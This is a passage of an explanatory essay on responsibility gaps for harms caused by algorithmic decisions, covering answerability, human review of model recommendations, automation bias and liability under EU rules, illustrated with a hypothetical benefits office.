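The barrier of many hands is that so many people build and run a system that it is hard to find out who caused a harm. In machine learning, one group may define the task, another choose the data, and others train, test and monitor the model. Developers also build on models trained by other companies, which had many contributors of their own. If the benefits model makes errors about self-employed people, the cause could be the records it was trained on, the engineer who chose them, or an office that used the model on people it was not built for. Cooper and colleagues think people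 can meet the technical challenge of tracing such a harm. They recommend auditing each stage of development, since an audit of the finished model may show that something is wrong without showing where.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when developers treat errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Better tools can turn a bug that once seemed inevitable into a sign of sloppy work. But machine learning has also made some errors easier to excuse, because every useful model makes some. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. Its developers can say they expected it to be wrong in the other 6 percent of cases.

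Developers can also make the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part in the death but had no intent. Developers can do the same with an error rate by describing it as a fact about the system, even though people chose to accept it. Cooper and colleagues describe how a developer could switch between calling a mistake expected and calling it a bug. If a patient won't accept that her missed tumour was within the expected error rate, the developer can blame a bug. If she rejects that too, the developer can reply that the system is performing to specification.

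People can blame even chance for harm. Showing the same training examples to a tumour-detection model in a different order can noticeably change how well it performs. A developer might call a poor result bad luck, but one who knows about this effect can train the model several times and compare the results.

The last barrier, ownership without liability, exists when a company claims strong rights over its software but denies responsibility in its terms of service for harm the software does. Companies also shift blame to users, and Cooper and colleagues cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. The benefits model's contract might state that the office makes every final decision. That could affect who pays, but it doesn't change what the developer knew about the model at the time of sale.

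Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is a different problem from the one in his lift example, because if a company ignores the rules, someone is responsible but nobody is making them answer.

One can test whether a barrier hides responsibility or removes it by imagining an investigator who has every email, contract and test result. In most of these examples, she would find someone who made a poor choice or broke a duty. The philosopher Peter Königs goes further, calling the gap a "philosophical mirage" in a 2022 paper that *Responsibility Gaps* discusses. He argues that today's AI systems are not truly autonomous, and that the harm comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. According to Oimann and Tollon, he thinks the difficulty is finding out how responsible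 each person is. His account fits the benefits office as first described, but not the careful office with the payroll mistake, where the investigator could read everything and still find no recklessness.

### A purchase that nobody wanted

When many people contribute to a decision, they can also leave a puzzle about responsibility that more evidence could not solve. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a committee that imposes a pay cut every member would have opposed. The same could happen when the city buys its model. Suppose three officers vote on three questions, and the city will buy the model if each question gets a majority.

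| | Accurate enough? | Affordable? | Fair to claimants? | Would this officer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | The city buys it |

Each officer can truthfully say she thought the city should not buy the model. Pettit proposes holding the organisation responsible as well as its members. A critic can answer that the officers agreed to this way of voting and could have asked for a final vote on the purchase itself. That criticism is fair if they foresaw the result, but they may not have.

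This puzzle arises without AI. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the responsibility gap from new AI systems always reduces to an older problem of this kind. Either only individuals can be responsible and the gap is a case of many hands, or people must accept that a group can be responsible too. This seems right for an office or an army, where there is always a group to consider. But turning to the group may only move the difficulty, since a group that took every reasonable care is no easier to blame than a person who did.

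### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI harms usually leave many people responsible. He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but most people would be appalled if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to demand that the driver explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, and that he owes them this even if they already know he was driving carefully.

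Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither clause requires her to have been at fault or to have foreseen what happened. If Kiener is right, the first step of the gap argument is false for answerability, because a person can be answerable for a harm she did not control and could not have predicted.

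He distinguishes this from strict liability in law, under which someone must pay or face a penalty even if she took every possible care. The lorry driver has to answer, but he can clear himself of blame by showing that he took care.

Kiener supports the view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe. He can no longer do that for this child, so he has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to her family. Kiener claims only that this best explains what the driver owes, not that it proves his view.

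David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver doesn't think he had a good reason to hit anyone, and he has no cause to drive differently in future. On this view, he might owe the parents kindness and information without being responsible for the death. But a passer-by could also give them information, and it would not be the same as hearing it from the driver. That supports Kiener's view, though it leaves open whether "responsibility" is the best word for what the driver owes.

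Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with the programmer and the owner of a self-driving car. Carol, the programmer, wrote software that speeds up on clear roads but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. One may be more strongly obliged to answer than the other, but neither is excused because the other also contributed.

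The answer changes if one person's work never took effect. In another version, Dan's settings make the car speed up. If they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan has to answer for that crash, though Carol may still have to explain why her backup was faulty.

In the benefits office, the engineers, the manager and the caseworker all contributed to the claimant's loss, and each had some duty to prevent wrongly stopped payments. The technician who installed the office's internet connection also contributed but had no such duty. The claimant might bear some responsibility if she had entered her earnings incorrectly.

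This helps her less than it might seem, because she now faces many people who can each tell her to try someone else. Kiener recognises the problem and presents it as a dilemma: holding everyone answerable is impractical, but singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust.

But being asked for an explanation is not a punishment, so asking one person first seems only slightly unjust. Kiener himself says it may be appropriate to start with those who bear more responsibility. For the claimant, that would be the office, because it stopped her payments and can restart them.

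Someone can also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead places responsibility in the military chain of command. Critics of volunteering ask how a declaration can create responsibility where there was none. Kiener answers that the volunteer was already answerable, and that by volunteering she permits others to call on her first, which would otherwise be unjust to her.

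A city could name someone to answer for the model's harms before switching it on. This would work well if she had the authority to stop the model and restore payments, but would be close to a sham if she were a junior employee who could only apologise. Naming her also could not settle who deserves blame, since volunteering for the role would not make her guilty of carelessness.

### Is it bad if no one is to blame?

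One remaining objection to answerability is that everyone involved may answer for a harm without anyone being guilty, which leaves no one to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed as well as absent. If people reliably explain themselves, acknowledge what happened and reassure those they harmed, he doubts that anyone also needs a person to blame. Blame would still be appropriate if their answers showed that someone was at fault.

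For the payroll mistake, this seems right. A claimant who gets her money, an explanation and an apology has little reason to want someone to blame. It is less convincing for the soldiers bombed in Sparrow's example, because no explanation or apology can restore what their families have lost. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but can find no suitable target. Another philosopher, Steven Kraaijeveld, argues that the desire to punish is a poor guide to whether anyone deserves punishment. The families' anger may be understandable without being a reason to convict a blameless officer.

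In a 2022 paper, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. *Responsibility Gaps* explains that he is concerned with tragic choices, in which even the right decision does harm that seems to call for a response. If a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it, the doctors could deny that the choice is tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or delegate it to a machine, which feels no anguish. Danaher thinks each option is sometimes appropriate, and that delegating is sometimes best even if it leaves no one responsible.

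This is a good argument for sparing the doctors the guilt they might feel over a choice with no good outcome, but a weaker one about what they owe the other patient's family. Someone at the hospital chose the machine and the rule it follows, and can explain both without accepting guilt.

Most of the benefits office's mistakes are not tragic in this sense. The claimant was entitled to her money, and paying her would have wronged nobody. Setting the threshold is more like a tragic choice, because with an imperfect model almost any threshold will cut off some households that qualify or pay some that don't. Leaving that choice to the software might relieve officials, but they don't have to make it in an emergency, and claimants would lose the people best placed to defend the threshold.

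### What each side means by "responsible"

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because its participants are repeating an older one without saying so. Before 1962, philosophers commonly assumed that a person's capacities, such as the ability to act otherwise, determine whether she is responsible, and that others may hold her responsible only if she is. Many readers take P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, published that year, to argue the reverse, that people are responsible because others respond to them with resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes.

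Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers on AI by which view they seem to assume:

- Sparrow and Heather Roff look for capacities such as control, find nobody who has them, and conclude that there is a gap.
- Himmelreich, Danaher and Kraaijeveld also start from capacities but doubt that there is a gap in responsibility. Himmelreich, for example, finds enough control in the commander's power over the risk.
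- Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from how people hold one another responsible. They think these practices can adapt to AI.

Oimann and Tollon found no one who starts from people's practices and still thinks there is a responsibility gap. This helps explain why the two sides have trouble persuading each other. Sparrow could accept everything Tigard says about changing practices and still insist that the commander did not control the weapon.

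If our practices of blaming determine who is responsible, young children would seem to become responsible as soon as enough people blamed them. Defenders of this view usually reply that the blame must also be fitting. Psychologists have found that people are willing to blame robots, so these defenders also need to say whether that blame is fitting. Philosophers who start from an agent's capacities can call blaming robots a mistake, but they then have to explain why people make it.

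Oimann and Tollon sorted only seven writers, and they did so by looking for words such as "control" and "autonomy". Their sorting is reasonable, but a simpler ambiguity weakens the gap argument at least as much. Matthias first says that a responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs or someone whom others may rightly resent or praise. He then says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. His first premise, that responsibility requires control and knowledge, is plausible if being responsible means being open to resentment, but much less plausible if it means being expected to explain oneself, as the lorry driver shows. The law has also long imposed some liability without fault.

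In the benefits office example, the answer differs for each meaning of "responsible". In the careless office below, the manager knew the error rate, allowed five minutes for each file and offered no appeal. In the careful office, everyone took reasonable care, but the payroll record was wrong.

| Meaning of "responsible" | Careless office | Careful office |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | The city, its manager, the caseworker and the developer | The same people and organisations |
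| Blameworthy | The manager, and the developer if it tested the model badly | Possibly no one |
| Liable | Whoever the law says must pay | Whoever the law says must pay |

A gap is therefore most plausible for blameworthiness and least plausible for answerability. According to the survey, filling a gap in one kind of responsibility may also leave another open. For example, punishing the manager would not explain the model.

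Answerability may also be easy to find partly because Kiener accepts so little as an answer. He says the lorry driver can simply say "I did my best, but I failed" and add that the failure was beyond his control. The child's parents might accept that, but a claimant who wants to appeal needs to know which facts counted against her. If the model is a neural network that its own engineers cannot interpret, they may be sincerely sorry but unable to tell her. Some philosophers treat people's inability to get reasons from public bodies as a separate gap. The city can avoid this gap by refusing to stop a payment because of a score that its staff cannot explain. If it buys such a model anyway, it has to answer for that purchase.

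## Whether a human reviewer can carry the responsibility

Governments and companies often have a person approve what a model recommends. The reviewer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes and answer for the result. A caseworker with five minutes for each file may not be able to do either.

### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can notice facts that never reached the model. If the claimant posts her payslip to the benefits office but the model reads only a payroll database, a caseworker who opens the letter can see that her income is under the limit. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, calls such facts "unobservables" and gives a defendant's remorse as an example. It adds that judges also respond to cues that predict little or nothing, such as a defendant's demeanour.

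A tribunal can also ask the reviewing caseworker which documents were on the screen and why they seemed to justify stopping the payments. The answers may be self-serving, but the claimant can compare them with the file. A caseworker who understands what losing the money will do to the claimant's household can also bear the moral weight of the decision, as Susienka wants.

There is some evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) criticizes human review, but it cites an evaluation of a tool that helps Allegheny County staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

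### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons have tried to define when a person is really in control of a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who is present may still not be in control, because they may lack information or simply press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two conditions for "meaningful human control".

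Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Tracing requires that people can trace each outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that this person must be able to understand what the system can do and appreciate their moral responsibility for it. An organisation can't satisfy tracing by picking an arbitrary employee, since the employee also needs suitable training and a practical way to intervene.

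The "system" includes the staff and their rules as well as the software. The benefits office fails the tracking condition if the claimant's payslip can't change the result at any stage. It could pass by having the model read payslips, by giving caseworkers time to read them, or perhaps by offering a very quick appeal. A manager who has read the test results and knows how a stopped payment affects a household might satisfy the tracing condition even if no caseworker does. Having a reviewer on every case is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting either condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the conditions necessary, so an office that meets both may still lack control in some other way.

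Kozlovski objects that moral reasons do not always favour one answer. If a claimant asks for another week to find her payslip, for example, the office has reasons to keep paying her and reasons to stop, and neither set may clearly outweigh the other. It is then hard to say which response tracks the reasons, or how a caseworker could fully justify choosing either. This is a problem for discretionary decisions, and it gives the council a reason to set a rule about late documents. It matters much less when the question is whether a household earned more than the limit, because that question has a correct answer.

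### What the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply systems that enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
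- stop it safely

These duties are mostly meant to make good review possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how long a reviewer should spend on a file or what share of errors a reviewer must catch. An office could warn its caseworkers about over-reliance and still give them 100 files a day, although a regulator might argue that caseworkers with that workload lack the necessary support.

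*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through EU product legislation. Systems already in use by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. But developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the benefits office were in the EU and its model counted as high-risk, the office might have until then to comply.

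### Two ways to get it wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to the first mistake. Green distinguishes two forms. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A caseworker who has the claimant's payslip open on the screen and still stops her payments has done the latter.

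On the day described earlier, five of the model's 100 recommendations were wrong, and the caseworker overrode two of the 100. The results depend on how many of those overrides were right.

| | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 of 95 | 1 of 95 | 2 of 95 |
| Wrong outcomes left | 3 | 5 | 7 |

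The caseworker therefore caught at most 40 percent of the errors. The office can work this out without opening any files, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of decisions they override. In the middle column, the caseworker spent eight hours reviewing and left as many wrong outcomes as the model would have produced alone.

More overrides would not necessarily help. Suppose a caseworker working without the model would get eight cases in 100 wrong, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The caseworker would be right and the model wrong in 5 × 0.92 = 4.6 cases, while the model would be right and the caseworker wrong in 95 × 0.08 = 7.6. They would disagree about 12 times a day, and the caseworker would be right only 38 percent of those times.

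An organisation buys a system because it outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Green describes this as one of the "ironies of automation". To improve on the model, a caseworker must know when to trust their own judgement over the score. They have good reason to do so when they have read a document that was not part of the model's input.

Counting errors also ignores how bad they are. Suppose the city considers wrongly stopping a benefit nine times as bad as wrongly paying one, and the caseworker is right in 38% of both kinds of disagreement with the model. Continuing a payment that the model would stop is then worth 0.38 × 9 − 0.62 × 1 = 2.8 on average, and stopping a payment that the model would continue is worth 0.38 × 1 − 0.62 × 9 = −5.2. On these numbers, the office should let caseworkers continue payments that the model would stop, even though most of those overrides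 would be mistaken. It should demand much stronger evidence before they stop a payment that the model would continue.

### What Green found

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes from other research that people can't reliably perform the oversight that any of the three approaches requires. He did not test how the 41 policies worked in practice.

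He objects to the first group because a token approval may be enough to avoid the restriction, as some of the legal tests discussed earlier show. His objection to the others is that reviewers are poor at judging which recommendations to reject. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

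Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to interpret a system's output, so a developer should test whether the system's explanations help reviewers find mistakes.

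The evidence of over-reliance is weaker for judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges treat risk scores as a shortcut. Judges often reject the recommendations, which makes the second kind of mistake more relevant.

### When people override a risk score

In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants predicted what defendants would do, some after seeing an algorithm's risk assessment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Seeing the assessment reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race when the risk was high. In another 2019 laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

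These experiments tested predictions, but a judge also has to decide what to do about the risk. Green cites research from several parts of the United States, including Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, showing that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. More people went to jail as a result. Some of the research also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

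Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends some convicted people for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. A simulation suggested that following every recommendation would have led to fewer prison terms and shorter sentences, but slightly more reoffending.

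Age, employment and marital status were associated with more lenient departures from the tool's advice. Some of these associations may reflect judges' views about who deserves mercy. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, which is much harder to defend.

Imai and colleagues used the strongest study design, running the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. Across 1,891 cases, they randomised whether the court saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool mentioned earlier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. Showing the recommendation made no significant difference to false positives or false negatives for reoffending.

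Some of the overrides may well have been right. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool's own recommendations produced more false positives than unaided human decisions. As with the caseworker's approvals, the rate of agreement alone doesn't show how much the tool influenced anyone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the trial as a study of "a judge". If only one judge took part, the results may reflect one person's habits.

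Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority outperformed an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that these judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive, but it supports the idea that extra information helps a reviewer who can tell which parts of it matter.

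Nearly all of this research is about American courts, and a benefits caseworker is in a different position. A judge has more authority and is used to defending decisions in public, while a caseworker may fear a manager's disapproval and have little time to form an independent view. But the jobseekers' caseworkers in the trial described earlier largely ignored their tool, so people with low status don't always defer to one. An office has to find out whether its own reviewers follow the tool too readily or ignore it too often.

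### Conditions for a real review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Sterz and colleagues that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. These requirements resemble the control and knowledge conditions for blame, and they lead to five practical conditions for the benefits office.

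| Condition | What the caseworker needs | How the office can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to read the file | Vary the daily caseload and compare the share of errors caught |
| Independent information | Evidence besides the score | Count the overrides that rely on a fact the model lacked |
| Competence | Knowledge of the benefit rules and the model's usual mistakes | Plant known errors and check whether overrides are right |
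| Authority to refuse | Overrides that take effect | Count how many overrides managers reverse |
| No penalty for refusing | No loss of pay, time or good appraisals | Compare how long approvals and overrides take, and how managers rate people who override often |

Workshops run by Faas and Kerstan's team show that a reviewer can do little without enough time. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

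Planted errors give the most direct measure of whether reviewers catch mistakes. The office could take old files whose correct answers it knows, attach wrong recommendations and mix them with the day's work, without letting them affect real payments. If a caseworker catches eight out of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 64 percent. If several caseworkers together caught 40 out of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 30 to 50 percent. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate.

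The office should also compare the results of review with what would have happened without it. Review changes the outcome only when someone overrides the model, so only the overrides need checking. At two a day, there would be 40 after 20 working days. If 24 were right and 16 were wrong, review would have prevented 24 of the model's 100 errors and added 16, leaving eight fewer errors overall.

Preventing those eight errors would have taken 160 hours of work, or 20 hours each. At an hour per appeal, the city could have heard 160 appeals in the same time, with claimants supplying documents that the caseworkers never saw. That is a strong argument for moving some staff from routine approval to appeals. But Green points out that with appeals, people have to seek help themselves after the harm has happened, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. The city could combine the two by reviewing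 only the recommendations to stop payments, before they take effect, and spending the time saved on appeals.

Review can also change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to repeated use. They propose measuring two effects that most trials leave out. The "habituation effect" is the difference in outcomes between someone who has used a tool all along and someone who uses it for the first time today. The "skilling effect" is the difference in outcomes between someone who has just lost the tool and someone who never had it, which can show whether using it has weakened people's own skills.

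*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article by the social psychologist Spatola (2026), describes research in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the tool were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. Judges in Virginia, however, came to rely less on theirs over time. A test in a caseworker's first week could therefore be misleading in either direction, so the office should repeat it.

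If all five conditions hold, a caseworker who misses a plain contradiction in a file deserves blame. If they don't, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job, although observers may blame the caseworker anyway. Either way, the caseworker doesn't have to answer for the threshold or the decision to buy the model.

### Can better design help?

Green accepts that some improvement is likely. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the model's suggestion. In the benefits office, this would keep the word "stop" on the screen from shaping how the caseworker reads the file. It would also show the office how well its caseworkers decide without the model. But it takes longer than approving a recommendation, so a city that bought the model to save staff time may not want to use this method.

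Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the model easier than overriding it, as in the Nevada plan described earlier. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of decisions that follow the model would make the burden more even.

Designers can also make the work more bearable. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition, felt cut off from the students and one another, and could not see whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work more stimulating,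 and a feature for sharing cases gave the tutors a sense of community.

The tutors still did not know whether their feedback mattered. The researchers conclude that an interface can't give reviewers this sense of impact if they never learn how their work changes the system or affects people. The study followed only eight tutors and examined their experience of the job rather than how many errors they caught, so it can't show that a better interface makes review more accurate. It suggests that the benefits office could make a cheap improvement by telling caseworkers what happened after each override and which of their approvals claimants later had overturned on appeal.

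### Making the institution justify the system

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify using an algorithm at all. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any proposed human review works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval through a democratic process.

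He wants this partly because human review lets an agency take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When people criticised the algorithm, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

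Green argues that policymakers who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. This is convincing for very poor systems. Detroit's police chief acknowledged that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and no reviewer should have to make up for that. The argument is less convincing for a model that gets 95 cases in 100 right and whose errors are easy to spot by checking a payslip. In that case, a well-tested review could be a sensible part of the system.

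Institutional oversight is difficult partly because the best evidence about reviewers comes from the office where they will work, and the agency needs that evidence before it may use the model there. The agency could run the model on real cases without using its output, test caseworkers on old files and then ask for permission to run a limited trial. Councillors who lack time or expertise might also approve a long report without reading it closely, much as a tired caseworker approves a recommendation.

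Councillors would at least be deciding about one system rather than 100 households a day, and they have the power to change the caseload, the threshold or the budget for appeals. They could require the office to publish its catch rate every few months and to suspend the model if the rate fell below an agreed level. None of this would restore a claimant's income, so she would still need to appeal. But if the office had told the council that its caseworkers would catch most errors, and tests with planted errors later showed they caught fewer than half, the office would have to explain why it kept using the model.

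## The case for making the organisation liable

A council that examines a model before approving it may prevent some mistakes, but a claimant who has already lost her income needs someone to pay her back. One view is that the organisation that used the model, or the one that built it, should pay even if no employee was at fault.

The case for making the organisation liable is that it chose the system, gains from it and can correct it. The city bought the benefits model to save staff time, and it can quickly change the threshold or the caseload. The caseworker did not choose the model, the threshold or the caseload. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that software cannot bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with whoever designed the system, set its thresholds, supplied its data, bought it and benefited from it.

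These reasons can support making different organisations liable, since the city can restart the payments but only the developer can retrain the model. The reasons also support compensation better than they support blame. Perhaps nobody was to blame for the payroll mistake described earlier, but it still seems unfair for one household to bear the cost of an arrangement that saves the whole city money.

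A right to compensation also lets injured people act when a regulator doesn't. New York City has enforced a law requiring yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit found the city's enforcement ineffective over the first two years, partly because officials had misrouted complaints.

### Three ways to claim

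An organisation is negligent if it owed someone a duty of care, took less care than was reasonable and so caused harm. In the careless office described earlier, a claimant could argue that a reasonable manager would have allowed more time for each file and offered an appeal. In the careful office, her claim would fail because everyone took reasonable care. A claim against either office might also fail because courts in many countries are reluctant to make public bodies pay for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

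Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the caseworker had the claimant's payslip open and ignored it, the city would have to pay. This helps the claimant because the city has more money than a caseworker. But the city is vicariously liable only if an employee did something wrong, and a model is not an employee. If the caseworker did everything anyone could do in five minutes, the claimant would have to show that the manager was at fault.

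Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. The injured person must still prove the defect. A model that is wrong in five cases out of 100 may not be defective if it is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Strict liability can also change how much care an organisation takes. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment costs a household 600, and an extra caseworker, paid 250 a day, would prevent one such mistake a day. Under negligence, a claimant has to persuade a court that a reasonable office would have hired the caseworker. Under strict liability, the city would owe 600 for each mistake, so hiring the caseworker would save it 350 a day. If the caseworker cost 700 a day, the city would probably keep making the mistake and compensate the household.

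The rule would backfire if a city had to pay only for the model's mistakes. The city might then go back to using caseworkers alone, even if they made eight mistakes a day and the model made five. It should therefore owe the same compensation for a wrongly stopped payment whether or not it used a model.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies strict liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). A 1985 directive still governs older products.

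Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model gives no alert and a patient dies. The developer could be liable to the family if the model was defective and the missed alert caused the death. If a nurse missed the signs too, the developer would still owe the same amount, because a third party's mistake doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability. A human reviewer therefore doesn't protect the developer from these claims. To sue the hospital, the family would usually have to rely on other national rules, unless the hospital built or substantially modified the model.

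The directive also covers machines that learn. Under its introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold a lift manufacturer responsible for what its lifts had learned on their own. Under the directive, the manufacturer could have to pay if one of those lifts learned to close its doors too early and broke the executive's arm.

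The manufacturer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence leaves a small version of Matthias's responsibility gap, though a country may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard to do from outside the company. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

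- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule about keeping logs
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

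None of this helps the benefits claimant much. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely economic loss or discrimination on their own. If losing her income had caused a medically recognised depression, she could argue that this was a personal injury. But she would also have to show that the model was unsafe, which the directive distinguishes from being unfit for use, and a model that misjudges earnings looks more unfit than unsafe.

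In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims under national law, including claims for losses that the product rules do not cover. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) note in *The accountability vacuum*. A European who loses income because of a model's mistake therefore has to rely on national law or data protection law without that help.

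### California removes an excuse

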